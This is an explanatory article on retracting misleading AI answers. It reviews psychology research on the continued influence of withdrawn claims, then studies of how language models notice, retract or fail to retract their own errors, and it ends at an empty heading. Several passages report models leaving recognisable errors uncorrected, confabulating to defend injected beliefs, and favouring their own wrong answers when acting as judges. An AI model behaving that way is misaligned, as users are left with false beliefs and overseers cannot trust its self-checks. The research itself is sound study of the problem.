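# Retracting and flagging misleading AI outputs after the fact

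## What it means to take back an AI's answer, and why a withdrawn claim can still persuade

A retraction of an AI output is a statement that something an AI system told a user earlier was wrong, or that the user should not rely on it. The retracted answer may be false, misleading or emotionally loaded. Sometimes the model that gave the answer takes it back, usually later in the same conversation. In other cases an oversight layer does, which is anything outside that model that checks its outputs, such as a filter, a second model or human staff. Newspapers and scientific journals published retractions long before chatbots existed, and psychologists have studied since the 1970s how people respond to learning that something they were relying on is false. People can remember a retraction well and still reason as though the claim were true.

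### One false answer, several ways to deal with it

Suppose a woman with a cold takes antibiotics left over from the previous winter and feels better six days later. She asks a chatbot whether the tablets cured her. It says they did, because antibiotics kill the virus that causes colds. This is false, since antibiotics act on bacteria and colds are caused by viruses. A few messages later, she asks how many tablets to keep at home for next time, and the chatbot replies that its earlier answer was wrong and that she should disregard it.

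That reply is a retraction, even though it leaves her without a right answer. If the chatbot had added that colds usually clear up on their own in a week or so, the reply would have been a correction, which is a retraction that also supplies the accurate information. A flag is a mark or warning attached to an output that stays visible. For instance, the company's software might put a line above the original answer warning of possible medical errors.

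Disowning is a model's statement that an earlier output does not represent its position or what it intended. It can accompany a retraction, but on its own it only describes the model, so the woman could read it and still not know whether antibiotics cure colds. The company could also remove the answer without telling her, in which case she would still believe it. This is silent deletion, and it is not a retraction under the definition above because nobody has stated anything.

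### The four links of the chain

A retraction works only if four things happen in order. A person or system detects the error, and then someone decides to act on it, which a company may decline to do because of the cost or the embarrassment. The message then has to reach the user, who may have closed the window hours ago, and the user's belief has to change.

Each step depends on the one before, so the chance that a false answer ends in a repaired belief is a product of four conditional probabilities:

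P(repair) = P(noticed) × P(acted on) × P(reaches the user) × P(belief changes)

Suppose these are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.5, numbers invented for illustration. The product is 0.12. Out of 100 false answers, the system catches 50, someone acts on 30 of those, 24 users see the message, and 12 of them end up with the right belief, even though no single rate looks disastrous. A perfectly persuasive message would only double the result to 24, because the other 76 users never see it. Catching every error, with the other rates unchanged, would also double it.

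The calculation simplifies in two ways. Its last factor treats belief as all or nothing, although belief comes in degrees. The calculation also starts only from false answers, so it leaves out the harm done when a system retracts a correct one.

Silent deletion fails at the third link, no matter how good the detection is. Psychologists have studied the fourth link the longest.

### The warehouse fire

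The continued influence effect is the tendency of a claim to keep shaping people's reasoning after they have learned that it is false. The standard experiment comes from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), which adapted a set of fictional reports that the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow wrote in 1988. Johnson and Seifert first presented the work in two conference papers, which give much of the detail.

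Students read a booklet about a fire at a stationery warehouse, one short message to a page, at their own pace and without turning back. Early on, a fire captain suggests that a short circuit in the wiring of a closet started the blaze. A police investigator then passes on reports that cans of oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders had been in that closet. The next messages fit those reports, describing thick oily smoke, intense heat, explosions, and toxic fumes that send two firefighters to hospital. Several pages later, the same investigator says that the closet had been empty before the fire.

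A control group read from the start that the closet was empty. In place of the withdrawal, they read that the two firefighters had left hospital. The control readers therefore knew everything true that the misled readers knew, but they had never read about the paint and the gas.

The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task, and filled in a questionnaire. Ten questions were about facts in the messages. Another ten required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions, why the fire was so intense, and why an insurer might refuse the claim. None of the inference questions mentioned the closet. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the answers that made sense only if someone had carelessly stored volatile materials there. The last two questions checked whether the students had noticed any correction.

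In a version with 61 students, Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, found that readers of the withdrawn claim made 3.40 such inferences on average, even though 80% of them recalled the correction. Readers who never saw a withdrawal made 3.88, a difference too small to tell from chance. A third group read about the same paint and cylinders as stock in a shop across the street, where they could not explain the fire. This group remembered the goods just as often but made only 1.13 such inferences. The claim therefore had to help explain the fire to have this effect, since merely having paint and gas in mind was not enough.

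In a second experiment, with 81 students, some readers learned directly after the withdrawal that firefighters had found gasoline-soaked rags and suspicious emptied steel drums, which gave them a new culprit. The averages per reader were as follows.

| | Paint and gas, never withdrawn | Withdrawn, nothing in their place | Withdrawn, then evidence of arson | Evidence of arson only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
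| Inferences that fit the paint and gas | 4.32 | 4.14 | 2.60 | 2.10 |
| Inferences that fit arson | 1.47 | 1.33 | 4.00 | 4.33 |
| Direct, unqualified mentions of the paint and gas | 3.47 | 3.71 | 3.25 | 0.29 |

A bare withdrawal had almost no effect, although 95% of the readers who got it could recall it. Readers given the arson evidence made inferences close to those of people who had never heard of the paint. However, the bottom row shows that these readers still mentioned the paint and gas about as often as anyone else who had read of them. The alternative explanation changed what they concluded about the fire far more than what came to mind, so even a good correction may not erase the original claim from memory. Much of the later advice on wording a correction starts from this distinction.

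### A gap in the story, or a retraction that does not come to mind

An early explanation was that people draw conclusions from a claim and, when it is retracted, discard the claim but miss some of the conclusions. If so, an immediate retraction should work much better, because people have had little time to draw conclusions. Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, tested this on 64 students by placing the retraction either on the next page or several pages later. Both groups drew on the paint and gas to the same extent, and far more than the control group. The 1994 article reports the same result. Some of the influence must therefore arise after the retraction, while people are answering new questions.

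Two accounts of why a withdrawn claim can still persuade dominate the literature. *Did he or didn't he?* (Mickelberg, Walker and colleagues, 2025) clearly states the first, in which people build a mental model of an event and update it as news comes in. Removing a central piece, such as the likely cause, leaves a gap. People find gaps uncomfortable, so they may prefer a complete model that is wrong to a correct one with a gap. On this account, a withdrawn claim should keep its influence if it explained something, and that influence should shrink when a new explanation fills the gap. The fire experiments support both predictions.

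The second account concerns retrieval and doesn't require a gap in the story. *I know It's false, but I keep thinking* (Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek, 2023) describes the claim and the correction as existing together in memory and competing. A cue can activate the claim automatically, whereas recalling the correction takes some effort. The claim influences the person when they fail to recall the correction, or recall it too weakly to suppress the claim. If this account is right, anything that makes the retraction easier to recall, such as repeating it, should reduce the claim's influence, and distraction should increase it.

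On the first account, the woman in the invented exchange goes back to crediting the antibiotics because she has no other explanation for getting better. On the second, she knows that the chatbot withdrew the claim, but her next sore throat reminds her of the antibiotics and not of the retraction.

High recall of the correction is only weak evidence against the retrieval account, because the students recalled it when asked about corrections and may not have thought of it while explaining the explosions. *To be continued*, a preprint reporting six experiments with 1,446 people, challenges the account more directly. Participants frequently relied on information that they themselves recognised as misleading, and they gave its relevance and explanatory value as their reasons. Failed memory cannot explain why those people relied on it. They appear to have weighed a useful falsehood against an unhelpful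 denial and chosen the more useful option.

A reader may also disbelieve the retraction, suspecting that the investigator was right the first time. Ecker and Antonio (2021), in *Can you believe it?*, set out to re-examine earlier findings that continued influence arises only in people who do not believe the retraction. Disbelief probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since many of the preprint's participants used a claim they recognised as misleading. The explanations are compatible, and different readers of the same retraction may keep relying on the claim for different reasons.

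### Why two questions about one claim get different answers

Readers tend to remember the retraction when asked "Do you believe there was paint in the closet?" because the question mentions the withdrawn claim. When asked "What caused the fire?", they look for something that could start a fire, and the paint is the best candidate they have. The less directly a question concerns the disputed fact, the less it reminds readers that the fact was withdrawn.

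The measured influence of a claim depends on what the experimenter asks, and even small changes of wording matter. In the 1993 experiment with 61 students, Johnson and Seifert asked outright what was responsible for the fire, and 13.1% blamed the volatile materials. But 64.5% made at least one direct, unqualified reference to those materials in their answers. Both figures cover all three groups, including readers who had no reason to doubt the claim, so they do not measure how well the retraction worked.

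The woman with the cold could sincerely say in a survey that antibiotics do nothing against colds, but she might still mention the tablets if asked what helped her last time. A company that tests its retractions only by asking people whether the withdrawn claim is true will overestimate how well the retractions work.

The opposite mistake is to treat every mention of paint as a sign that the person still believes it was in the closet. A person who mentions paint when asked about explosions may be guessing, or using whatever the story provides. Laurent and colleagues make this point, and their data illustrate it. Their participants spread ten points over four possible answers to each of six inference questions. People who had never read about the paint and gas still gave the matching answers 15.8 points in total, close to the 15 that an even spread would produce. Continued influence is therefore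 the excess over such a control group's total.

### How large the effect is, and where it fails to appear

That excess also appeared in the French replication, though it was smaller than in the original. The 21 people who had read the withdrawn claim gave the matching answers an average of 21.7 points, and the control group gave them 15.8. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores, was 0.69, compared with 1.52 in the 1994 experiment. The estimate is imprecise because the study had only 44 people, and its 95% interval runs from 0.08 to 1.29. Laurent and colleagues also replaced the open questions with multiple choice and ran the study online, and either change could have shrunk the effect.

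The remaining effect is much smaller still when pooled over many experiments. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020), in *A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation*, combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that correction does not, on average, entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was a correlation of –0.05 (negative only because of how it was coded), equivalent to a d of roughly 0.1. The p-value was 0.045, just under the usual threshold of 0.05. So the effect that remains is typically small, and this literature does not show that corrections barely work.

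An average near zero can still include large effects in particular conditions. Walter and Tukachinsky found corrections less effective when the misinformation came from a credible source, when people had met it several times beforehand, and when time passed before the correction. Several of these conditions could plausibly arise in a long conversation with a chatbot the user trusts. Repetition also makes a statement easier to process and therefore seem truer, even to people who know better, according to earlier research reviewed in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026). The finding on delay seems to conflict with the 1992 result, where an immediate withdrawal did no better than a later one. But the later withdrawal came only a few pages further on in the same booklet, so the experiment is weak evidence about a retraction that arrives the following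 week.

Walter and Murphy (2018), in *How to unring the bell*, pooled 65 attempts at correction and found a moderate effect on belief, a correlation of 0.35. This measures how far corrections move belief, which is separate from how much influence survives them. The correlation was 0.27 for health claims, 0.48 for misinformation that experimenters had invented, and 0.14 for real-world misinformation. The warehouse fire was invented, while a false belief about antibiotics is real-world misinformation that people may also have picked up elsewhere. Experiments with invented stories may well overstate how far corrections move belief.

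Researchers still disagree about how to pool such studies. In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (December 2025), Chan and Albarracin defended their meta-analysis of science-related misinformation, which combined research on belief updating, belief perseverance, debunking, correction and continued influence.

Some experiments find no effect at all. Connor Desai and Reimers ran a computerised version of the fire study in 2019, and their misled and control groups referred to the paint and gas equally often. Laurent and colleagues point to a difference in the materials. The control readers learned that a closet "reportedly containing cans of oil paint and gas cylinders" had been empty, so the denial itself introduced them to the claim. The result could mean that the correction worked completely, or that the control group was contaminated by its own correction. Connor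 Desai and Reimers gave an interpretation closer to the second. Each page also stayed on screen for at least ten seconds, which may have made people take in the retraction more thoroughly.

Withdrawn claims about people do not always keep their influence either. Mickelberg and colleagues showed participants 27 statements about a fictitious man named John, one of which was damning, for example that he had an affair with his best friend's wife. A later statement retracted it. In one of three experiments the retracted statement still affected participants' final impression of John, and in the other two they discounted it fully. The gap account offers a possible reason, since removing one item from a list of loosely related facts about John leaves less of a gap than removing one from a story about a fire. But this explanation is not sufficient, because Mickelberg and colleagues had deliberately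 added a statement that fitted the accusation, such as a visit to a marriage therapist. An earlier study by several of the same researchers did find lasting influence from a withdrawn diagnosis of schizophrenia or depression, where the false label matched a prejudice that people already had.

### The backfire effect

A more alarming possibility is that correcting people can backfire, making them believe the falsehood more strongly than before. *Misinformation lingers in memory* (Pluviano, Watt and Della Sala, 2017) reported this backfire effect for beliefs about vaccines. When Ecker and colleagues repeated the test in 2023, none of their conditions increased vaccine misconceptions relative to either a control group or the participants' own starting point.

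One failed replication would not settle whether corrections backfire, but pooled results also suggest that they usually don't. Walter and Murphy found that corrections reduced belief in misinformation on average, even in politics, one of the hardest areas. Backfire may still occur in narrower circumstances, and Rani and colleagues cite work suggesting that retractions can sometimes backfire when people's attention is divided. Fear of backfire is a poor reason to withhold a retraction from a user who has already read the false answer. Telling someone about a falsehood they never encountered carries a different risk, as the 2019 control group suggests.

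### Belief perseverance

The fire studies grew out of an older problem that experimenters had created by deceiving participants. Psychologists who do this are supposed to debrief participants afterward, which means revealing the deception and giving them the facts. In *Perseverance in self-perception and social perception*, Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked whether debriefing works.

In two experiments, one with 60 high school students and one with 144 undergraduates, all of them female, researchers told participants that they had done well or badly at distinguishing authentic suicide notes from fake ones, an unfamiliar task that supposedly measured social sensitivity. The scores were false and had been assigned at random before anyone judged the notes. Participants understood and accepted this when the researchers explained it in the debrief, but those who had been told they succeeded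 still rated their ability higher and expected to do better in future than those who had been told they failed. Observers who had watched the session and overheard the debrief also kept their mistaken impressions. Psychologists use the term belief perseverance for cases like these, in which a belief survives the complete loss of the evidence that produced it.

*Perseverance of Social Theories* (Anderson, Lepper and Ross, 1980) examines why people keep believing a claim after its evidence is withdrawn. Stanford students read case notes on just two firefighters, written to suggest that people who take risks do better at the job, or that they do worse. The students wrote a page explaining the pattern, and most of them then learned that the cases were invented. All of them estimated how many more risky choices good firefighters make on a test than bad ones. Among students who had seen the positive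 pattern, those who weren't told the cases were invented put the difference at 51.8 percentage points, and those who were told put it at 36.0. Students who had seen no cases put it at 25.5, so about 40% of the original shift survived. Anderson and colleagues argue that a student who has worked out why bold firefighters succeed still has that reasoning after the cases are discredited. A chatbot commonly supplies an explanation along with its claim, but these students wrote their own, so the parallel is loose.

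Ross and colleagues found that a "process" debriefing helped. They told participants that the scores were false and also explained perseverance, the tendency to hold on to such impressions, and why it happens. This generally removed participants' mistaken beliefs about themselves. A related remedy worked less well in *Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010). Participants who read a detailed description of the continued influence effect before seeing any misinformation relied less on the retracted information, but did not disregard it entirely. A general reminder that the media do not always check their facts helped even less.

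## How a model recognises its own earlier mistake

Debriefings and warnings only help once somebody knows that a claim was false. The researchers in the firefighter and suicide-note experiments knew because they had made the claims up. A company that runs a chatbot usually doesn't know which answers are false, and its users know even less. Unless a person checks the answer, an error will be found only if the model that made it detects it, or if another session or model finds it on review.

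A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it processes the text in its context window, including everything it has written so far in the conversation. A false statement in its reply therefore becomes input for every later token, and the model could immediately follow it with "that is wrong". Models seldom do this, even when they can answer questions that expose the mistake.

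### Errors within the model's own knowledge

A model that does not retract a false answer may lack the knowledge to reject it. To rule that out, Yang and Jia (2025), in *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, tested models only on mistakes that the models could identify when asked separately.

The questions came from two datasets that models often answer incorrectly. Wikidata questions ask for a person with a given profession and birthplace, such as a writer born in Oran. Celebrity questions name a parent and ask for a child. Models are much worse at this than at naming a celebrity's parent. A model may correctly name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but fail to name him when asked who her son is.

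Suppose a model is asked to name a politician born in New York City and answers Hillary Clinton. The researchers then ask the same model, in a separate exchange, where Clinton was born and what her profession is. If it replies "Chicago", it has contradicted its own answer, and the researchers add the example to their set of wrong answers. If it replies "New York", they discard the example. They also keep a set of right answers that passed all these checks, to see how often the model would take back a correct one.

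These "continuation datasets" are named for the next step, in which the researchers gave the model the question again, with the answer already in place as the start of its reply, and let it continue writing. The model may stop there, or it may add that Clinton was born in Chicago and so doesn't fit. That addition counts as a retraction even if the model never finds a politician who does fit. A larger model, Llama3.3-70B, judged whether each continuation contained a retraction and agreed with human readers on 77 of 80 examples.

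This selection makes the test easier, because it includes only wrong answers that the model has the knowledge to reject. Ignorance therefore cannot explain a low score. The model presumably retracts a smaller share of all its errors, since those include errors about things it doesn't know.

### Retraction recall and precision

Yang and Jia scored the models on two measures:

Retraction recall = wrong answers taken back ÷ all wrong answers

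Retraction precision = wrong answers taken back ÷ all answers taken back

Neither precision nor recall is informative alone. A model could achieve perfect recall by retracting everything it said, or perfect precision by making a single justified retraction. The three small models tested were much closer to the second extreme.

| Model | Wikidata recall | Wikidata precision | Celebrity recall | Celebrity precision |
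|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B | 0.258 | 0.901 | 0.148 | 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.112 | 0.882 | 0.029 | 0.967 |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.132 | 0.988 | 0.015 | 0.882 |

Even the best of these models failed to retract about three quarters of its recognisable errors. A larger model, Llama3.1-70B, did better on Wikidata, with a recall of 0.53 and a precision of 0.91, but still missed nearly half. The Celebrity precision figures for Qwen and Olmo deserve little weight because they are based on about 30 and 17 retractions, respectively.

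The wording of the question also strongly affected how often the model retracted. When the researchers asked Llama3.1-8B questions beginning "Can you name", such as one about a footballer born in Naples, it took back 46% of its wrong answers. When they began the questions with "Which" and added "Just name one", it took back only 6%. A recall figure therefore depends on both the model and how the question is asked, and a chatbot with instructions to be brief may retract less than the same model without them.

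### Why a precision of 0.9 can be misleading

Precision also depends on how many of the answers were wrong. Yang and Jia aimed for equal numbers of right and wrong answers, and the published rates for Llama3.1-8B on Wikidata fit a split of the 1,202 test answers into 601 right and 601 wrong. On that split, the model took back 155 wrong answers and 17 right ones.

At these rates, the model would retract about 258 of 1,000 wrong answers and 28 of 1,000 right ones. But most chatbots are right more than half the time. Suppose that only one answer in ten is wrong and the retraction rates stay the same. Out of 1,000 answers, the model would then retract about 26 of the 100 wrong ones and 25 of the 900 right ones, so roughly half of its retractions would be false.

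Yang and Jia do not make this calculation, but it follows from their figures. In general,

precision = (e × r) ÷ (e × r + (1 − e) × f)

where e is the share of answers that are wrong, r is the recall, and f is the share of right answers that the model takes back. For Llama3.1-8B, r is 0.258 and f is about 0.028. A small f does a lot of damage once right answers greatly outnumber wrong ones.

The estimate for when one answer in ten is wrong is rough. The models got so few of these questions right that Yang and Jia added correct answers from a reference list, so some false retractions were of answers the model might never have given. On easier questions, f could be lower. Recall could also be lower, because the model cannot recognise many ordinary errors. Still, anyone who reports the precision of a retraction system should also report the share of wrong answers in the test.

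### A probe for momentary belief

Yang and Jia considered two reasons why a model might leave a recognisable error uncorrected. Its internal state might mark the answer as false without affecting the text, or it might mark the answer as true at that moment.

A model processes text in successive layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. A linear probe multiplies each of those numbers by a weight and adds up the results. The researchers trained probes to tell right answers from wrong ones on 2,400 questions from three other general-knowledge datasets. None of this training involved retraction. They then applied the probes to the hidden state directly after the model's answer in the continuation datasets, and called the resulting score the model's internal belief. The term doesn't imply that the model has convictions in the way a person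 does.

The probes were poor at telling the models' right answers from their wrong ones, despite being trained to do so. They were much better at predicting which answers the model would take back. This supports the second explanation. The model can correctly say that Clinton was born in Chicago when asked directly, but just after it has named her as someone born in New York, its hidden state usually resembles the state that follows a correct answer.

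A low belief score is also different from uncertainty. The researchers tried to predict retraction from how evenly the model spread its probability over possible tokens, and from how often it gave the same answer when asked five times. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect prediction, these measures scored only 0.518 and 0.533. A company that watches for hesitant wording or low token probabilities may therefore learn little about which answers the model would retract.

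Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, found a related signal in models that they had instructed to verify an answer and then correct it. The signal appears at the line break right after the answer. It helped predict which errors the models would detect, beyond what their stated confidence predicted. It also predicted which errors they could fix, which nothing in their visible behaviour did. Both studies found an evaluation of the answer at the point where the answer ends. However, the models in the Google DeepMind study were told to check their answers, and a user who has just received a confident answer often won't think to ask for a check.

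### Changing the belief score

A probe shows only that belief and retraction go together. To find out whether one causes the other, Yang and Jia altered the hidden state directly, a technique called steering. At each layer they averaged the hidden states for right answers and for wrong answers in the probe's training data, and took the difference:

v = average state after right answers − average state after wrong answers

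They then added a multiple of v to the hidden state at the last token of a new answer, or subtracted it, and left all later tokens alone. Subtracting pushes the model toward treating the answer as wrong. The models took back more than 70% of all the answers in a test set after subtraction and almost none after addition.

Pushing the models toward disbelief did not make them better at identifying wrong answers. On Wikidata it raised Llama3.1-8B's recall to 0.93, but precision fell to 0.52, about what a model would get by retracting answers at random when half of them are wrong. The published rates imply that the model also retracted about 87% of its right answers. The experiment is good evidence that the belief signal controls retraction, but pushing models toward disbelief is not a remedy by itself.

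Part of the effect comes from whether the model keeps writing. Without steering, Llama3.1-8B ended its reply immediately after the name in 74% of the Wikidata examples. When steered toward disbelief, it almost never stopped there, and it tended to add details such as a birthplace, which can expose a conflict with the question. Adding the word "is" after the name, which forced the model to continue, raised recall from 0.26 to 0.57 but lowered precision to 0.83. Adding "is" had no effect on the Celebrity questions.

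The remaining effect runs mainly through attention, which lets a model draw on earlier tokens as it writes. Attention weights set how much each earlier token counts, and value vectors carry the information taken from it. Yang and Jia copied the weights and the value vectors separately from a steered run into an unsteered one, keeping the added "is". Copying the weights raised Wikidata recall only from 0.57 to 0.59, while copying the value vectors raised it to 0.98, as high as full steering. So steering changes what later tokens take from the answer far more than how strongly they attend to it.

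It is less clear how far these findings extend beyond short factual answers. The researchers also tested steering on 188 school mathematics problems that Llama3.1-8B had got wrong, intervening at the model's first mistake. Steering toward disbelief led to the right final answer in 38% of cases. But steering toward belief did so in 18%, so part of the improvement may come from disturbing a calculation that would otherwise have failed.

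### What fine-tuning changed

The most direct way to get more retractions is to train for them. Yang and Jia fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, on a small set of examples in which each right answer continued with "is the correct answer" and each wrong one with "is not the correct answer". They also tried steering the model toward disbelief in an answer only when a separate probe classified that answer as wrong. The probe was trained on the model's own answers and was about 82% accurate.

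The table gives the results for Llama3.1-8B on Wikidata. The first and third columns of figures are Yang and Jia's. The other two follow from their rates by the calculation above.

| | Wrong answers taken back | Right answers taken back | Precision when half of answers are wrong | Precision when one in ten is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 26% | 3% | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Steered toward disbelief throughout | 93% | 87% | 0.52 | 0.11 |
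| Steered selectively | 74% | 18% | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| Fine-tuned | 85% | 24% | 0.78 | 0.28 |

Fine-tuning more than tripled recall, but it also made the model retract about eight times as many correct answers. The loss of precision looks modest on the balanced test, but if one answer in ten were wrong, more than two thirds of the model's retractions would be false. Users who see so many false retractions may well start to ignore them all.

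Yang and Jia argue that the training improved the model's belief signal and didn't just teach it a phrase. Their original probes tracked correctness better in the fine-tuned model, and the original steering vectors still controlled its retractions. This is encouraging, but the test questions were of the same kind as the training questions. A company would also need reliable labels for which answers were right, and if it had them for every topic, it would have little need for the model to notice its own errors.

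### The same error in the model's reply or in the user's message

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests the gap between knowledge and behaviour in another way. It places an error, such as the statement that 1 + 1 is 3, either at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues, or in the user's message, which the model then answers. The question and the wording of the error are the same in both versions. If a model corrects the error in the user's message but not in its own reply, a lack of arithmetic knowledge cannot explain the failure.

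Tsui's measure of this difference is

blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the error in the model's reply ÷ accuracy with the error in the user's message)

where accuracy is the share of cases in which the model still reaches the right final answer. If the model never gets there even with the error in the user's message, the blind spot counts as zero. On one set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B recovered from 65.2% of errors in the user's message and 1.9% of errors in its own reply, so its blind spot there was 1 − 0.019 ÷ 0.652, or 97%.

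The test has 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics problems with an inserted reasoning error, and 448 harder problems with errors that models had actually made. The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without special training in reasoning. Among commercial models, it was 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the average blind spot by 89.3%. On the school mathematics problems, accuracy after an error in the model's own reply rose from 18% to 80%. This resembles the effect of "is" in Yang and Jia's experiment, except that "Wait" also suggests that something may be wrong. Because every item in Self-Correction Bench contains an error, the benchmark cannot measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer, which is needed to calculate retraction precision.

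Tsui traces the blind spot to training data. In most of the ordinary instruction datasets Tsui examined, the typical example contains no words such as "wait" or "however" that signal a change of course. In two large datasets of reasoning models' output, the medians are 30 and 170 such words per example. Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 examples from one of these two datasets reduced its blind spot by 76%, even though more than 98% of the examples were not about mathematics. The model seems to have learned a general habit of reconsidering.

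Tsui also found a direction in the hidden states that separates text in the model's role from text in the user's role. Steering away from the model's role made two small models correct more of their own errors. But "Wait" hardly moves the hidden state along this direction, so at least two mechanisms must be involved. It is unclear whether either overlaps with Yang and Jia's belief signal.

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that the experimenter inserted, so it does not estimate how often a chatbot overlooks its own mistakes in ordinary use. Tsui also took errors that small models had made and left uncorrected, and presented them in the user's message. The models then recovered from only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. They knew enough to catch at least that many, and may have missed the rest either because they lacked the knowledge or because they failed to use it. The low recovery rate is also a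 reason not to expect too much from relabelling a model's output as someone else's. Yang and Jia's models could expose every error in their test, but only because the researchers had broken each one down into simple questions, such as where a person was born.

*Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens* (2026) similarly found that four small open models did not detect their own errors during step-by-step reasoning, although expressions of doubt inserted from outside steered them away from wrong paths. Even when given the location of the error, the models solved fewer than 40% of the problems. The study recommends using an external monitor to detect errors and the model to repair them.

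### Reasoning models

Most of the models so far are small or old, and they answer straight away. Reasoning models, which include the leading systems of 2026, write out long working before they answer and often reverse themselves along the way. Yang and Jia left them out for this reason. Tsui included several and found a small blind spot, in some cases a negative one. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 recovered from 91.6% of the school mathematics errors in its own text and 88.9% of those in the user's.

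Such reversals usually happen before the user has an answer. They prevent some false answers, which is better than retracting them, but they do not show that a model will revisit a mistake it made three messages ago.

*Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reversal. Reactive correction follows a visible contradiction or a failed check. In proactive correction, the model rechecks a step although nothing has visibly gone wrong. Ordinary models showed almost only reactive correction, while reasoning models regularly showed both. The claim that antibiotics cured a cold contradicts nothing else in the conversation, so only proactive correction could catch it. The study counted only workings that went wrong and then recovered, so it doesn't show how many never recovered.

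*FoE* (2026) found that reflection in large reasoning models removed only a very small part of their errors. After a model reached its first solution, its further reflections became rarer, shallower and more often incomplete. Some reworded a step and then continued with the same faulty logic.

A self-check can also inherit the fault it is supposed to find. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests* (2026), researchers altered the internal state of reasoning models so that it represented a different request from the one in the prompt. In one case, they replaced the topic of quarks with an antibiotic. When told to quote the request back as a check, the model reported that the user wanted a haiku about an antibiotic. In 24 such self-checks, a small reasoning model never recovered the true topic, although the original request was still in its context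 window. Nobody tampers with a chatbot like this in ordinary use, but the experiment shows how a check can fail when it draws on the same internal state as the mistake.

### Self-checks that spoil right answers

A model that reviews its own work risks retracting correct answers. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tested a procedure in which a model judges its own response and revises it if it finds fault. With a single verification call, the procedure made more right answers wrong than wrong answers right.

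*REIN* (2026), a method that combines reflection on a draft with the option to abstain, had better results. Reflection corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts (11.0%) and made 22 of 2,454 right ones wrong (0.9%). About 23% of these drafts were wrong to begin with. If both rates stayed the same, reflection would introduce more errors than it corrected once fewer than about 8% of drafts were wrong, so a more accurate model would gain less from this kind of check. This calculation leaves out the benefit of abstaining, and most of the method's 262 abstentions started from wrong or unreliable drafts.

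Current frontier models show the same trade-off. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models can tell when an error in a computer simulation undermines a recommendation based on that simulation. Thirteen models made their choices and then reviewed them. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors, while GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, so reviewing barely improved Terra's results. GPT-6 Astra, one of the strongest models available, mostly had the opposite problem from Yang and Jia's small models. It was already good at rejecting invalid recommendations, and the review helped mainly by restoring valid ones that it had wrongly rejected.

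Studies disagree on whether stronger models are better at recognising their own mistakes. Yang and Jia's 70-billion-parameter model had twice the recall of the 8-billion-parameter model from the same family. But *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) found that two weaker models corrected their own errors at 1.6 to 1.7 times the rate of a stronger one, and proposes that strong models make fewer but deeper mistakes. Both results can be true because Yang and Jia excluded mistakes that a model could not recognise, which are probably the deeper ones. Training is more promising than size alone. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), even small models judged their own solutions far more accurately after training on verification, and also became better at checking another model's solutions.

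### Review in a fresh session

If a model's own conversation makes it harder for the model to recognise its mistakes, a simple remedy is to start a new one. *Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The model produced 30 pieces of code, technical documents and presentation scripts, and five errors were deliberately planted in each. Claude then reviewed them under four conditions, usually three times each. The scores are F1, the harmonic mean of precision (here the share of reported problems that match a planted error) and recall (the share of planted errors found). F1 is low if either is low.

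| Where the review took place | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New session, finished work only | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Original session, one review | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| New session, finished work and the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Original session, second review after the first | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, but its lead over a single review there was too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.26). The first version of the paper had claimed that advantage too, based on one run in which the fresh session scored 37.2%; it scored 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. Song later excluded one run of the single self-review because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the result files. With that run included, the fresh session would still look significantly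 better. Song deserves credit for the correction, which leaves the modest claim that a second review is better done in a new session than in the original one.

Even that comparison is confounded by language. The reviews in the original session were in Korean and those in the fresh sessions in English, while the software matched all of them against Korean descriptions of the errors. This could have favoured either side. Fresh-session reviews also found few of the planted errors, on average 1.4 out of five. They reported an average of 3.1 other problems, although some of these may have been real faults that nobody had planted.

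Song also used fresh sessions to check a draft of the paper itself. One session found 15 errors, including numbers in the abstract that didn't match the tables, but missed that 7 of the 15 references had invented or incorrect author names. Another session, told to check the references, found those errors. A reviewer's instructions may matter as much as whether it works in a fresh session.

Starting a new session removes the conversation, but the same model still does the checking. *Verification Mirage* (2026) measured how much models still favour their own mistakes in this situation, using questions about medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, in a fresh context and without knowing which model had written them. Every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than the others', even after the researchers adjusted for some judges being more lenient and some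 errors more convincing. The odds of a model accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the answer was its own. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 20% of other models' wrong answers would accept about 37% to 68% of its own.

### A different model as reviewer

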